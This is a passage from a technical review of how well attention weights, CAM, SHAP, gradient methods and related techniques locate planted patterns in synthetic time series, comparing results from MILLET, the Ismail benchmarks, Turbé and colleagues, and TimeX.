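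They suggest that the problem may extend to time series classification but did not test this. Whether it does probably depends on how the network produces its output. PatchTST joins the vectors of all positions and passes them to a linear layer, so information from every patch reaches the output even without attention. The classifier of Schwenke and Atzmueller does the same, so it too could in principle work without attention. A classifier that uses only a dedicated summary position needs attention, because the series can reach that position no other way. Its attention weights therefore at least describe a route the information had to take.

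Liang and colleagues also built a dataset by planting a triangular bump, 10 time points long, every 80 points on a sine wave with a little noise. The bump's height depends on a hidden state, and each state depends only on the one before, so a good forecaster should rely on the most recent bump. PatchTST received 336 time points in 21 patches, four or five of which contained part of a bump.

PatchTST's attention weights had almost the same distribution on patches with and without a bump, and in one example the latest relevant bump got almost no weight. But PatchTST had not learned the task. Its forecasts for the largest bump were often far too small, even though the previous bump determined its height. The flat weights may therefore be an accurate description of a network that didn't use the bumps. The experiment is evidence that PatchTST's attention did not learn to find the bumps, but it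 doesn't test whether attention weights are faithful when a network does use a planted segment.

### Planted lags judged by eye

In *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) took the more optimistic view that a better attention mechanism can produce better maps. Their network, CrossScaleNet, splits the input into patches and compares them with its own forecast at another time scale, rather than only with each other.

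They tested it on eight synthetic forecasting datasets. In each, the value to be forecast depends on two or three known variables at known lags (the number of time steps back). For example, the important lags are 1 to 15 in the first dataset and 48 to 57 in the sixth. Four datasets emphasise recent time points and four emphasise older ones, which is a sensible way to detect networks that always give most weight to the latest values.

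Delibasoglu and Heintz compared the attention maps with the planted lags only by eye, although the lags would have made AUC-PR easy to calculate. They judged CrossScaleNet's map the best, though not always exact. PatchTST's was roughly right. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed to be interpretable, did poorly on two datasets, and iTransformer failed.

Two of these comparisons are not fair tests of attention. iTransformer normally computes attention between channels, so its weights aren't suited to locating time points. PatchTST processes each channel separately, so it forecasts the target from the target's own past, without the variables that determine it. Its attention map may accurately show which inputs it used and still differ from the planted lags.

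The paper compares different attention mechanisms inside CrossScaleNet by their forecasting errors. On the first dataset, the mean squared error was 0.302 with ordinary self-attention, 0.019 with attention between patches and 0.017 with the new mechanism. Delibasoglu and Heintz take such results as evidence of better temporal saliency. A large drop in error suggests that the network found the relevant lags, but it doesn't show that the attention weights point to them.

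They scored the maps numerically only on real data, using perturbation tests. On air pollution data, removing the 10% of time steps with the highest weights changed CrossScaleNet's forecasts by 0.373, compared with 0.139 for PatchTST and 0.076 for iTransformer. When 50% were removed, PatchTST's forecasts changed most, by 0.519, compared with 0.432 for CrossScaleNet. Each map was tested on its own network, so a high score may mean that the map is accurate or that the network is sensitive to missing values. Removing random time steps from each network's input would help distinguish these explanations. Gradient and SHAP maps of the same networks would be a further check, and a later section covers how those methods perform on transformers.

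## CAM, SHAP and attention on the same convolutional networks

In *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023), Joseph Early and five colleagues evaluated CAM, SHAP and attention weights on one synthetic classification dataset, WebTraffic. Their network, MILLET, is a convolutional classifier with a different last step, and it scores each time point as it makes a prediction. The design comes from multiple instance learning, in which a model learns from labels on whole groups of items. Here each series is a group and its time points are the items.

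### Ten classes of web traffic

Each WebTraffic series imitates a week of visits to a website, recorded every ten minutes, which gives 1,008 time points in a single channel. The generator multiplies a noisy daily cycle by a weekly one:

x(t) = weekly(t) · [daily(t) + noise].

Both cycles are lopsided sine waves of the form

(a/2) · sin(u − sin(u)/s) + b,

where u completes one turn per day or per week, a is the height from trough to peak, b is the average level and s controls the skew. The generator draws new settings for each series, so the backgrounds differ in size, shape and timing.

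One class contains only this background. Series in the other nine classes also contain a planted pattern, which Early and colleagues call a signature.

| Class | Signature |
|---|---|
| None | No change |
| Spikes | Each time point has a 1% chance of a sudden jump up or down |
| Flip | The window runs backwards in time |
| Skew | One side of the window is stretched and the other compressed |
| Noise | Extra random noise |
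| Cutoff | Values close to a constant between 0 and 0.2 |
| Average | A moving average over 5 to 10 points |
| Wander | A linear trend that ends 2 to 3 units above or below the background |
| Peak | A smooth rise and fall |
| Trough | A smooth fall and rise |

Every signature except Spikes fills one window of 36 to 288 time points at a random position. The training and test sets each have 500 series, 50 per class. The mask marks the whole window or, for Spikes, the individual spikes, about ten per series.

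This design avoids some weaknesses of simpler datasets. One class has no pattern, and the windows in the other eight have the same distribution of lengths and positions, so neither length nor position reveals the class.

The mask is still too strict for some classes. As with xaitimesynth's pulses, it includes the faint edges of Peak and Trough, whose shaping curve is below a tenth of its maximum height in 57% of the window. For Spikes, a high score one time point away from a spike counts as an error, although a convolutional network needs the neighbouring points to recognise a spike.

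The released code is a better guide for rebuilding the dataset than the written description, which seems to overstate the noise. The description gives the background noise a standard deviation of 2 to 4, about as large as the daily swing. The Noise signature, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1, would typically raise that standard deviation by only about 3%. Yet the best network classified at least 86% of the series correctly in every class except Peak.

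### Five ways to pool the same vectors

Early and colleagues used three convolutional networks: a fully convolutional network (FCN), ResNet and InceptionTime. FCN is the simplest, and InceptionTime, which applies filters of several lengths in parallel, is the most complex. Each network produces a vector of 128 numbers for each time point, so its last feature maps are as long as the input, and a map built from them doesn't need stretching before it is compared with the mask.

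The networks then pool these vectors into class scores in one of five ways. Let h_t be the vector at time point t, n the number of time points, and f(h) = Wh + b a linear layer that returns one score per class. Three of the five use an attention weight, a_t, which is computed from h_t by a small two-layer network ending in a sigmoid that keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax weights, these weights don't have to add up to 1.

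| Pooling | Class scores | Map for class c |
|---|---|---|
| Global average | f((1/n) Σ h_t) | CAM |
| Attention | f((1/n) Σ a_t h_t) | a_t |
| Instance | (1/n) Σ f(h_t) | f_c(h_t) |
| Additive | (1/n) Σ f(a_t h_t) | a_t f_c(a_t h_t) |
| Conjunctive | (1/n) Σ a_t f(h_t) | a_t f_c(h_t) |

Early and colleagues proposed conjunctive pooling themselves and took the other MILLET options from earlier work.

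The five options are less different than they look. Because f is linear, they reduce to three formulas for the score of a class with weights w and constant b:

- global average and instance pooling: (1/n) Σ w · h_t + b
- attention and additive pooling: (1/n) Σ a_t (w · h_t) + b
- conjunctive pooling: (1/n) Σ a_t (w · h_t + b)

The instance map is therefore a CAM plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking of the time points. Attention and additive pooling compute the same class scores from the same vectors and weights, and differ only in the map that the experimenter reads from them. Conjunctive pooling differs from these two only in that it multiplies the constant by the attention weight. These equivalences follow from the published formulas. They make the comparison informative because a difference between the attention and additive maps has little to do with what the two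 networks can compute.

The networks do differ in other ways. The four MILLET versions add an encoding of each time point's position and use dropout, which randomly sets 10% of the vector values to zero during training. They also pad the ends of each series with copies of the boundary value instead of zeros. Early and colleagues made this last change because zero padding had biased the networks towards the start and end of the series. The average-pooling networks, which were explained with CAM, still used zero padding.

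For each combination of network and pooling, the team trained five copies from different random starts and averaged their outputs. The accuracies of these ensembles were:

| Pooling | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average | 75.6% | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| Attention | 82.0% | 86.6% | 93.6% |
| Instance | 78.2% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Additive | 81.4% | 85.8% | 94.0% |
| Conjunctive | 81.8% | 85.0% | 94.0% |

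InceptionTime gives the clearest test of the maps because it had the highest accuracy, which hardly depended on the type of pooling. FCN with average pooling misclassified almost a quarter of the series, so some of its poor maps may accurately show that the network missed the signature.

### AOPCR and the budget for SHAP

Early and colleagues used NDCG@n to compare the maps with the mask. A random ranking scores about 0.14 on average over the nine classes with a signature, since the windows cover about 16% of a series and the spikes only 1%. The measure is undefined for the None class because it has no planted points.

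Their perturbation score, AOPCR, stands for "area over the perturbation curve to random". It compares the fall in the class score when the experimenter deletes the highest-ranked points, in ten blocks of 5%, with the average fall for three random rankings. If P_i is the class score after i deletions in the map's order and R_i is the average score after i deletions in random order, then

AOPCR = (1/10) Σ (R_i − P_i).

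If the class score averages 2 when points are deleted in the map's order and 12 when they are deleted in random orders, AOPCR is 10. A random map scores about 0, and a negative value means that deleting the highest-ranked points lowered the class score less than deleting random ones. Because AOPCR uses raw class scores, it allows a fair comparison only between maps of the same network.

For SHAP, the team treated each of the 1,008 time points as a separate input and ran the model on 500 random subsets of them. They rejected KernelSHAP's usual sampling because it would start with all the subsets containing only one point and all those missing only one, which would require 2,016 model outputs. A KernelSHAP regression on their 500 samples would have more unknown coefficients than equations.

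The small budget may not be the only reason for SHAP's poor results. In an ideal case, 162 planted points each add the same amount to the output, nothing else matters, and every subset contains a random half of the series. Comparing the average output with and without each point over 500 subsets would then put planted points in about 62% of the top 162 places. This rough estimate is far better than the NDCG@n of 0.25 to 0.28 that SHAP achieved. The network may also have reacted more to the unfamiliar gaps left by hiding scattered time points than to the missing evidence.

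### CAM and SHAP scores

The main results table in the paper gives only the best pooling method for MILLET and for SHAP, but the appendix has separate scores. These are the results for InceptionTime:

| Pooling | AOPCR, own map | NDCG@n, own map | AOPCR, SHAP | NDCG@n, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global average (CAM) | 12.47 | 0.707 | – | – |
| Instance | 13.19 | 0.704 | −4.02 | 0.259 |
| Additive | 10.27 | 0.684 | −5.95 | 0.249 |
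| Conjunctive | 11.10 | 0.694 | −5.36 | 0.246 |
| Attention | −1.60 | 0.420 | −5.38 | 0.249 |

SHAP did badly on both measures, whichever pooling the network used. Its rankings matched the mask better than random rankings did, but deleting the points it ranked highest did less damage than deleting random points.

The published scores don't include SHAP on the average-pooling networks, so CAM and SHAP never explained exactly the same model. The instance row fills this gap, because its map follows the CAM formula and SHAP explained the same ensemble. The gap in NDCG@n is 0.704 to 0.259. FCN and ResNet gave a similar picture:

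| Map | FCN, AOPCR | FCN, NDCG@n | ResNet, AOPCR | ResNet, NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 12.78 | 0.532 | 21.00 | 0.582 |
| Instance | 12.84 | 0.540 | 23.09 | 0.584 |
| Additive | 14.52 | 0.532 | 24.88 | 0.589 |
| SHAP, instance network | 1.98 | 0.283 | −0.04 | 0.257 |
| SHAP, additive network | 0.90 | 0.270 | −1.08 | 0.250 |

This is good evidence against computing SHAP for 1,008 separate time points from 500 samples, but little evidence about computing it for segments. Early and colleagues left segments out because grouped time points give a coarser map than MILLET's. In later tests by Le Nguyen and Ifrim, windowed versions of SHAP located planted sine waves well, which suggests that grouping would have helped. SHAP was also slow. On a real dataset with 463 time points per series, one explanation took 6.5 seconds, while a conjunctive network produced its prediction and map together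 in 8 milliseconds.

The difference between CAM and MILLET is much smaller. In the main table, MILLET beats CAM on both measures for every network, except on InceptionTime, where CAM has an NDCG@n of 0.707 and MILLET 0.704. Early and colleagues attribute this exception to MILLET's sparser maps, which can leave out part of the planted window. The conjunctive map for Cutoff, for example, mainly highlighted the start and end of the window rather than the middle.

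That may explain why the additive and conjunctive maps scored slightly lower, but 0.704 is the score for instance pooling, which uses no attention and has the same formula as CAM. A gap of 0.003 is also too small to need an explanation. When Rehman and Mondal retrained MILLET, NDCG@n varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.013 to 0.019. They trained single networks, and ensembles should vary less, but each number here comes from only one ensemble.

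MILLET's wins on NDCG@n are no more convincing. The main table reports the best of four pooling methods for each network and measure, while CAM has only one result for each. On FCN, MILLET's AOPCR comes from additive pooling and its NDCG@n from instance pooling, so no single model achieved both. Averaged over the three networks, CAM, the instance map and the additive map locate the planted windows about equally well, with NDCG@n scores of 0.607, 0.609 and 0.602.

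MILLET's higher AOPCR may come from the changes to training rather than the pooling. Early and colleagues added their changes one at a time to InceptionTime on three real datasets. Average AOPCR fell from 1.59 to 0.84 with conjunctive pooling and position encodings, then rose to 2.06 with the new padding and to 3.16 with dropout. They note that it is unknown whether padding and dropout would also have improved the average-pooling networks, so CAM may have been at a disadvantage.

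### What the attention weights got right and wrong

On InceptionTime, attention weights scored 0.420 on NDCG@n, about three times the score a random ranking would get. This was better than SHAP's 0.249 on the same ensemble but well below the additive map's 0.684. Early and colleagues found that attention was generally worse than the other MILLET maps because it gives only one map for all ten classes.

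Attention and additive pooling require separately trained networks, which may rely on different parts of the series. This would normally make the comparison hard to interpret, but it is less of a concern here because their formulas give the same class scores. The networks also have the same number of parameters and started from the same random seeds. Their accuracies on InceptionTime were 93.6% and 94.0%, a difference of two series out of 500. Most of the gap between 0.420 and 0.684 therefore probably comes from using the weight alone instead of combining it with the class score at each time point.

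Some doubt remains because the two versions don't always learn the same way. On 85 real datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time series classification, FCN averaged 78.1% accuracy with attention pooling and 83.5% with additive pooling. A cleaner test would train one attention-pooling network and score both its attention weights and its contributions, a_t(w · h_t).

The negative AOPCR is compatible with an NDCG@n well above chance, because deleting highly weighted points that count against the predicted class raises that class's score, which can cancel the effect of deleting points inside the window. Separate maps for each class help explain errors such as those of the conjunctive network, which was only 76% accurate on Peak, mostly because it misclassified those series as None. For some of these series, the Peak map still highlighted the right place, so a user could see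 that the network had detected the bump but not given it enough weight.

Attention also did poorly on the UCR datasets, which have no mask. Its average AOPCR was 0.47 on FCN, 1.51 on ResNet and −0.94 on InceptionTime, compared with 6.53, 6.45 and 4.14 for CAM. The weakness is therefore not limited to one network or to WebTraffic, although AOPCR shows only that deleting the highlighted points had little effect.

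A more serious limit is that attention did not improve InceptionTime's accuracy, which was 93.8% with equal weights and 93.6% with learned ones. The equal-weights figure comes from instance pooling, which uses the same padding, dropout and position encodings as the attention version, so the comparison serves as the test that Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed for text. Nothing in training forced the learned weights to mark the window, since the vectors h_t could carry all the necessary information about which points mattered. Attention raised FCN's accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%, so FCN's weights would make a better test.

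On WebTraffic, raw attention weights were much worse at marking the planted window than weights combined with class scores, but the network could do without attention weights. It is still unclear whether raw weights would mark the window on a network that depended on them.

### WebTraffic in 2026

Rehman and Mondal used WebTraffic again in 2026 to develop SEA-Net, a classifier with about a tenth of MILLET's parameters. Their main comparison includes no CAM, SHAP or plain attention, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the order that Early and colleagues found. It does provide new results for conjunctive pooling on the same three backbones, after a shorter training schedule:

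| Network | Accuracy | NDCG@n | AOPCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime (mean of four runs) | 88.8% | 0.681 | 2.46 |
| ResNet (one run) | 77.2% | 0.554 | 2.95 |
| FCN (one run) | 74.2% | 0.533 | 3.83 |

InceptionTime again scores well above ResNet and FCN on NDCG@n. On AOPCR the order is reversed, with FCN first. In the 2023 results, ResNet had by far the highest AOPCR, although its maps matched the mask much less closely than InceptionTime's. Together, the two studies are a strong reason not to use AOPCR to decide which network has the better maps.

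SEA-Net also changes how MILLET uses attention. It computes a separate weight for each class and multiplies it by the class score at each time point. It then averages only the highest products, so the many background points cannot dilute a short signature. In single runs, keeping the top 10% of time points gave an NDCG@n of 0.755, compared with 0.722 for keeping all of them. Keeping 5% was worse than 10%. AOPCR was highest when the network kept half the points, but NDCG@n was then only 0.732.

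The full model reached an NDCG@n of 0.765, averaged over three runs. Rehman and Mondal acknowledge that they also used WebTraffic to design SEA-Net, so this score may be optimistic. The improvement over MILLET was measured with attention and class scores combined, so it does not show that class-specific weights alone would locate the signature.

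## How results change with the network architecture

The WebTraffic networks were all convolutional, so they can't show whether the same attribution methods work on an LSTM or a transformer. In their 2020 benchmark, Ismail and colleagues compared an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. They found that the choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method did.

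The team tested ten methods, but not CAM or raw attention weights. Three estimate SHAP values: Gradient SHAP, DeepSHAP and permutation sampling. Four others use gradients or similar backward passes: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, and DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on. The remaining three replace or shuffle inputs and measure the change in output.

### How the benchmark measures precision and recall

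To evaluate a map, the team took the highest-scored cells that together held a given share of the map's total saliency, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. They replaced these cells with fresh background values and measured the network's accuracy. They also calculated precision and recall for the same cells, and reported the areas under the resulting curves.

Both measures are weighted by saliency. The benchmark's *Supplementary Material* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) defines them as follows:

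- precision = saliency of highlighted cells inside the mask / saliency of all highlighted cells
- recall = saliency of highlighted cells inside the mask / saliency of all cells inside the mask

In the ten-point map used earlier to compare metrics, a cut-off of 0.7 highlights points 4, 6 and 8. Two of these are among the three planted points, so ordinary precision and recall are both 0.67. Weighted precision is 1.7/2.4 = 0.71, and weighted recall is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85.

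The benchmark's weighted recall can't be read as the share of the box that a map found, because planted points with zero saliency drop out of the formula. If the score of point 5, the missed planted point, fell from 0.3 to 0, the map would be worse, but weighted recall would rise to 1.

For the random control, the team picked one of the methods at random and shuffled its scores among the cells. Shuffling real scores is better than drawing new ones because it preserves the skew of a typical map, in which a few cells hold most of the saliency. Masking a given share of saliency therefore replaces about as many cells in the control as in a real map.

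### Right time points, wrong channels

The team also scored the maps separately for time points and for channels, counting a time point or channel as informative if any of its cells was. The area under the precision-recall curve was higher for time points than for channels. For channels, recall was very high and precision very low, because the maps highlighted almost every channel at an important time point.

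Each Rare Time dataset has a matching Rare Feature dataset, so informative time points and informative channels are about equally common overall. A difference in prevalence therefore doesn't explain this gap.

Ismail and colleagues call the exact mechanism an open question. The way a TCN's first layer combines channels probably contributes. The gradient for a cell is the sum of the signals backpropagated from the filters, each multiplied by the filter's weight for that channel. All channels at a time point share the same signals, so their gradients differ only because of the weights. If the box moves between channels from series to series, the network can't set any channel's weights to zero, and every channel gets a large gradient when the signals are large.

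Another of the team's tests fits this account. They treated the channel-by-time grid as an image and trained an ordinary image network on it, with filters that slide along both axes. Its gradient maps highlighted the informative cells. With handwritten digits, a TCN's maps were also readable when the team fed in each image as one long channel, but they were harder to read with 2 or 28 channels. Ismail and colleagues warn against taking this as advice to treat time series as images, since accuracy often suffers.

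### A convolutional network at chance level

The paper shows most of its results as graphs but gives exact figures for the TCN on two layouts. The precision and recall columns are areas under the weighted curves. The accuracy column is the area under the accuracy curve as masking increases, so lower is better. The last row in each half gives the results for a correction method covered below.

| Layout and method | AUC-PR | Precision | Recall | Accuracy area |
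|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Box, gradients | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.90 |
| Middle Box, DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.30 |
| Middle Box, SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.00 |
| Middle Box, rescaled gradients | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.20 |
| Moving Box, gradients | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.35 |
| Moving Box, DeepSHAP | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.05 |
| Moving Box, SmoothGrad | 0.241 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.90 |
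| Moving Box, rescaled gradients | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.00 |

The table has no row for the random control, but the share of informative cells gives an estimate of its score. According to *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021), which reuses the benchmark, both boxes cover 30 channels and 30 time points, or 36% of the cells. A random map therefore has a precision of about 0.36 at any cut-off. The area under its precision curve would be between 0.29 and 0.36, depending on how the calculation treats the ends of the curve, and the area under its recall curve would be between 0.40 and 0.50.

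All three unmodified methods fall within these ranges on Middle Box and do no better on Moving Box. This agrees with the team's conclusion that maps were often similar to random ones. DeepSHAP's lead over gradients, 0.344 to 0.331, is therefore no reason to prefer it.

The finding about time points needs qualifying, because the TCN's maps must also have made errors in timing. A map that highlighted all 50 channels at exactly the right time points would have a precision of 60% on Middle Box, and the TCN's maps scored far lower.

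SmoothGrad had the lowest accuracy area of the three unmodified methods on both layouts, which should mean it was the best of them at finding the cells the network needed. But its AUC-PR was the worst on Middle Box and lower than DeepSHAP's on Moving Box. Masks and perturbation tests also gave conflicting results earlier with other networks.

These scores may not generalize. In the 2021 paper, DeepSHAP's precision on the TCN for Middle Box was 0.365 above the random control, a margin larger than the full 2020 score of 0.344. Different backgrounds or a different training run could explain the difference, but the 2021 paper doesn't discuss it. The 2020 table shows that a TCN can have chance-level maps, but it doesn't show that this is typical.

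### Temporal saliency rescaling

Because the maps seemed better at finding time points than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score the two separately and combine the results. Temporal saliency rescaling works with any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary saliency map.
2. Set all channels at one time point to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. This is the time point's relevance. Repeat for every time point.
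3. At each time point whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and measure the change in the map in the same way. This is the channel's relevance. At all other time points, it is zero.
4. Multiply the two relevances to get the score of each cell.

Step 3 of the pseudocode in the main paper sets the chosen channel to zero for the entire series, but the version in the supplement does so only at the chosen time point. The supplement's version matches the description and is probably the intended one.

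On the TCN, rescaling raised the AUC-PR of plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 on Middle Box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on Moving Box. However, the areas under the precision curve, 0.381 and 0.326, are still close to 0.36, the fraction of cells that are informative. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad or, according to the supplement, Gradient SHAP. Both methods add random noise, so their maps change from run to run even on the same series.

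The method takes a lot of computation. With 50 channels and 50 time points, it needs 50 maps for step 2. Examining every channel at every time point takes another 2,500, although keeping only the most relevant tenth of time points reduces this to 250. Grouping channels reduces the number further. The variant that needs the fewest maps scores each channel once for the whole series, which takes 100 maps in total. For a 12-lead ECG with 1,000 time points, that variant would need 1,012 maps for a single prediction.

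The variant that takes less compute can give high scores to segments where nothing was planted. If the planted pattern appears early in channel 1 and late in channel 2, both channels and both periods are relevant, so the product of their scores is also high late in channel 1 and early in channel 2.

Rescaling also measures changes in the map rather than in the network's output. A linear classifier has the same plain gradient map for every series, so setting inputs to zero never changes the map, and every rescaled score is zero. This could happen in practice, since ridge regression solved similar box datasets perfectly. Integrated gradients would avoid the problem because its scores depend on the input values.

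### Why an LSTM's map fades

The LSTM was the hardest network to explain in the 2020 benchmark. For every method tested, masking the highest-ranked cells lowered the LSTM's accuracy no faster than masking random ones. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) had already described a cause, vanishing saliency.

An LSTM's prediction depends on an early time point only through the states in between. The gradient for time point t is therefore a product with one factor for each later step:

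∂S/∂x_t = ∂S/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_{T−1}) · … · (∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t) · ∂h_t/∂x_t,

where S is the class score, h_t the state after time point t, and T the last time point. The team argues that the terms containing weight matrices die out over many steps, so what survives depends mainly on the forget gate, the multiplier that sets how much of the old state to keep. If the gate is 0.9 at every step, a signal from 50 steps back shrinks to 0.5% of its size. At 0.99, 61% is left.

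Input-cell attention gives the gradient a shorter route. At step t, the network computes

A_t = softmax(W_2 tanh(W_1 X_tᵀ)) and M_t = A_t X_t,

where X_t contains all the time points so far and W_1 and W_2 are learned. Each row of A_t is a set of attention weights over these time points. The LSTM receives the mixtures in M_t, or their average, so the gradient can go straight from the last step to any time point.

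The team tested this on Gaussian noise with 100 channels and 100 time points, and planted a box the same way as the 2020 benchmark. The box lay in the first 30 time points, the middle 40 or the last 30. They measured the distance between each gradient map and the mask, scaled so that a map of zeros would score 1 and a perfect map 0.

| Network | Early box: accuracy | Early box: distance | Middle box: accuracy | Middle box: distance | Late box: accuracy | Late box: distance |
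|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% | 1.006 | 98.6% | 1.003 | 100% | 0.985 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7% | 1.004 | 53.2% | 1.003 | 100% | 0.990 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100% | 0.973 | 100% | 0.963 | 100% | 0.973 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100% | 0.914 | 100% | 0.891 | 100% | 0.903 |

Results for the early box are weak evidence about saliency because the plain LSTM barely beat guessing, so there was little for a saliency map to explain. Vanishing gradients also hinder training, so the network probably never learned to use the box. The middle box is a fairer test because the LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy and must have used the box. Even so, its saliency map was no closer to the mask than a map of all zeros.

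The gradient is still correct, because it measures the effect of a tiny change in the input. An LSTM may retain early evidence so strongly that such a change makes no difference to the output. But a reader would be wrong to take the map as a list of what the network used.

Input-cell attention had the best maps for every box position, though a distance of 0.89 is still far from 0. Its similarity score for the middle box was only 0.124, but even a perfect map of a box covering 16% of the cells would score only about 0.14, because the score compares the map with the absolute values of the series, including the noise.

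On brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, the plain LSTM's maps highlighted only the last few time steps. Input-cell attention removed this bias, but it requires training a different network, so it can't help explain an LSTM that is already in use.

### Saliency guided training

The 2021 paper tries to improve the maps by changing how the network learns instead of how it is built. For each batch of series, saliency guided training does the following:

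1. Compute the gradient for every cell.
2. Make a copy of each series in which random values replace the cells with the smallest gradients.
3. Update the network so that it classifies the original correctly and gives nearly the same class probabilities for the copy.

A network trained this way should learn to ignore irrelevant cells, which should reduce the noise in its gradients. The share of cells to replace ranges from 2% to 90% in the paper, depending on the dataset and network. With real data, nobody knows how many cells are irrelevant, so this share would be hard to choose. On a standard image dataset, this training also took about three times as long as ordinary training and used twice the memory.

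The paper gives numbers for comparing networks, which the 2020 graphs do not. It uses the same four networks and one dataset for each of the ten layouts. Test accuracy was 99% or 100% throughout, so a failure to learn can't explain poor maps. The table shows precision minus the precision of the random control, averaged over the ten datasets, before and after switching to guided training.

| Network | Gradients | Gradient SHAP | DeepSHAP |
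|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 → −0.119 | −0.088 → −0.069 | −0.098 → −0.109 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 → 0.118 | 0.198 → 0.250 | 0.214 → 0.272 |
| TCN | 0.106 → 0.168 | 0.235 → 0.288 | 0.263 → 0.280 |
| Transformer | −0.054 → −0.062 | 0.069 → 0.023 | −0.014 → −0.055 |

These results support the claim that the network matters more than the method. The paper tested six methods. With ordinary training, switching networks changed average precision by 0.20 to 0.36 for a given method, while switching methods changed it by only 0.03 to 0.18 for a given network.

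In the paper's averages for ordinary training, the plain LSTM scored lower than the transformer on both precision and recall for all six methods, although the paper states that transformers had the worst maps. The transformer does stand out in its response to guided training, which lowered its precision for five of the six methods but clearly helped the TCN and the LSTM with input-cell attention.

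The paper also treats negative values as similar to random, although the LSTM's are much worse than random. On Middle Box, its gradients scored 0.280 below a random control that can't be much above 0.36, so nearly all the highlighted cells were outside the box. Vanishing saliency predicts this, because if the LSTM highlights only the last few time points and the box has already ended, the map will miss the box far more often than a random one would.

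Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo report that guided training removed the LSTM's bias towards late time points. On Middle Box, though, the improvement depended on the saliency method. The gap to the random control shrank from −0.261 to −0.036 for integrated gradients but stayed at −0.280 for plain gradients.

Part of the lead that DeepSHAP and Gradient SHAP have over plain gradients could also come from the size of the data values. Like integrated gradients, both methods account for how far each value is from the reference, and informative cells have larger values on average. On Middle Box, a map of each cell's absolute value, which doesn't use the network, would put about 45% of its saliency inside the box, compared with 36% for a random map.

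### A task that depends on frequency

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, objected that a constant added to a box can be detected from a simple average. Their own series have six channels and 500 time points, and two of the channels each contain a sine wave 100 time points long. The class depends on whether the two frequencies sum to more than a threshold, so a network has to recognise a pattern over time in both channels.

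They trained a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer, and tested six methods, four of which estimate SHAP values. They did not test CAM or attention weights. Although the positions of the waves are known, the team ranked the methods with a perturbation test, replacing the highest-scored cells with noise and measuring the relative drop in the output for the class. They had trained the networks with random blocks of noise covering up to 80% of each series, so that the perturbed series would resemble the training data.

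The table shows the area under the curve of this drop on the synthetic data, where higher is better.

| Method | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling (SHAP) | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
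| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random scores | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

Permutation sampling came first on every network, tied with Gradient SHAP on the transformer. It also came first on two real datasets, engine noise and ECGs, except with the convolutional network on ECGs, where DeepSHAP and Gradient SHAP scored higher. Permutation sampling was also the slowest method. The best substitute was integrated gradients for the LSTM, DeepSHAP for the convolutional network, and either Gradient SHAP or integrated gradients for the transformer.

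KernelSHAP estimates the same quantity as permutation sampling, but it did no better than random scores on two of the three networks. The most likely reason is a poor estimate, because the input had 3,000 separate cells. KernelSHAP also did badly on WebTraffic, where each time point was a separate input.

Random maps also scored highest on the transformer, which suggests that its output is more sensitive to noise, so its high scores don't prove that its maps were the most accurate. Permutation sampling beat the random maps by 0.25 on the LSTM, 0.45 on the convolutional network and 0.54 on the transformer, but these margins also depend on how each network reacts to missing data. Scoring the same maps against the known positions of the waves would have allowed a better comparison.

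Turbé and colleagues also found that the size of a score generally did not reflect the size of its effect on the output. A cell with a score of 0.1 was usually more important than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for 10% of the output. This is a good reason to use the scores only as a ranking.

### Transformers on harder patterns

Queen and colleagues tested their explainer, TimeX, on transformers, scoring it against masks for the four datasets of spikes, trends and quiet stretches. They compared it with five methods, none of them SHAP, CAM or attention weights. The table shows AUC-PR for TimeX and three of those methods. Dynamask learns a mask by perturbing the input, and the guided column shows results for plain gradients combined with saliency-guided training.

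| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Dynamask | Gradients with guided training | TimeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.220 | 0.531 | 0.832 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.442 | 0.573 | 0.712 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.330 | 0.314 | 0.489 | 0.688 |
| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.139 | 0.345 | 0.867 |

TimeX scored highest on three of the four synthetic datasets and practically tied with integrated gradients on the fourth, LowVar. Its largest lead was on SeqComb-MV, the only one with four channels. On real ECGs, with the QRS complex as a stand-in for a mask, TimeX scored 0.472 and integrated gradients 0.418. TimeX requires training a second network, which takes more work than reading the original network directly. The paper reports that TimeX also did well on LSTMs and convolutional networks.

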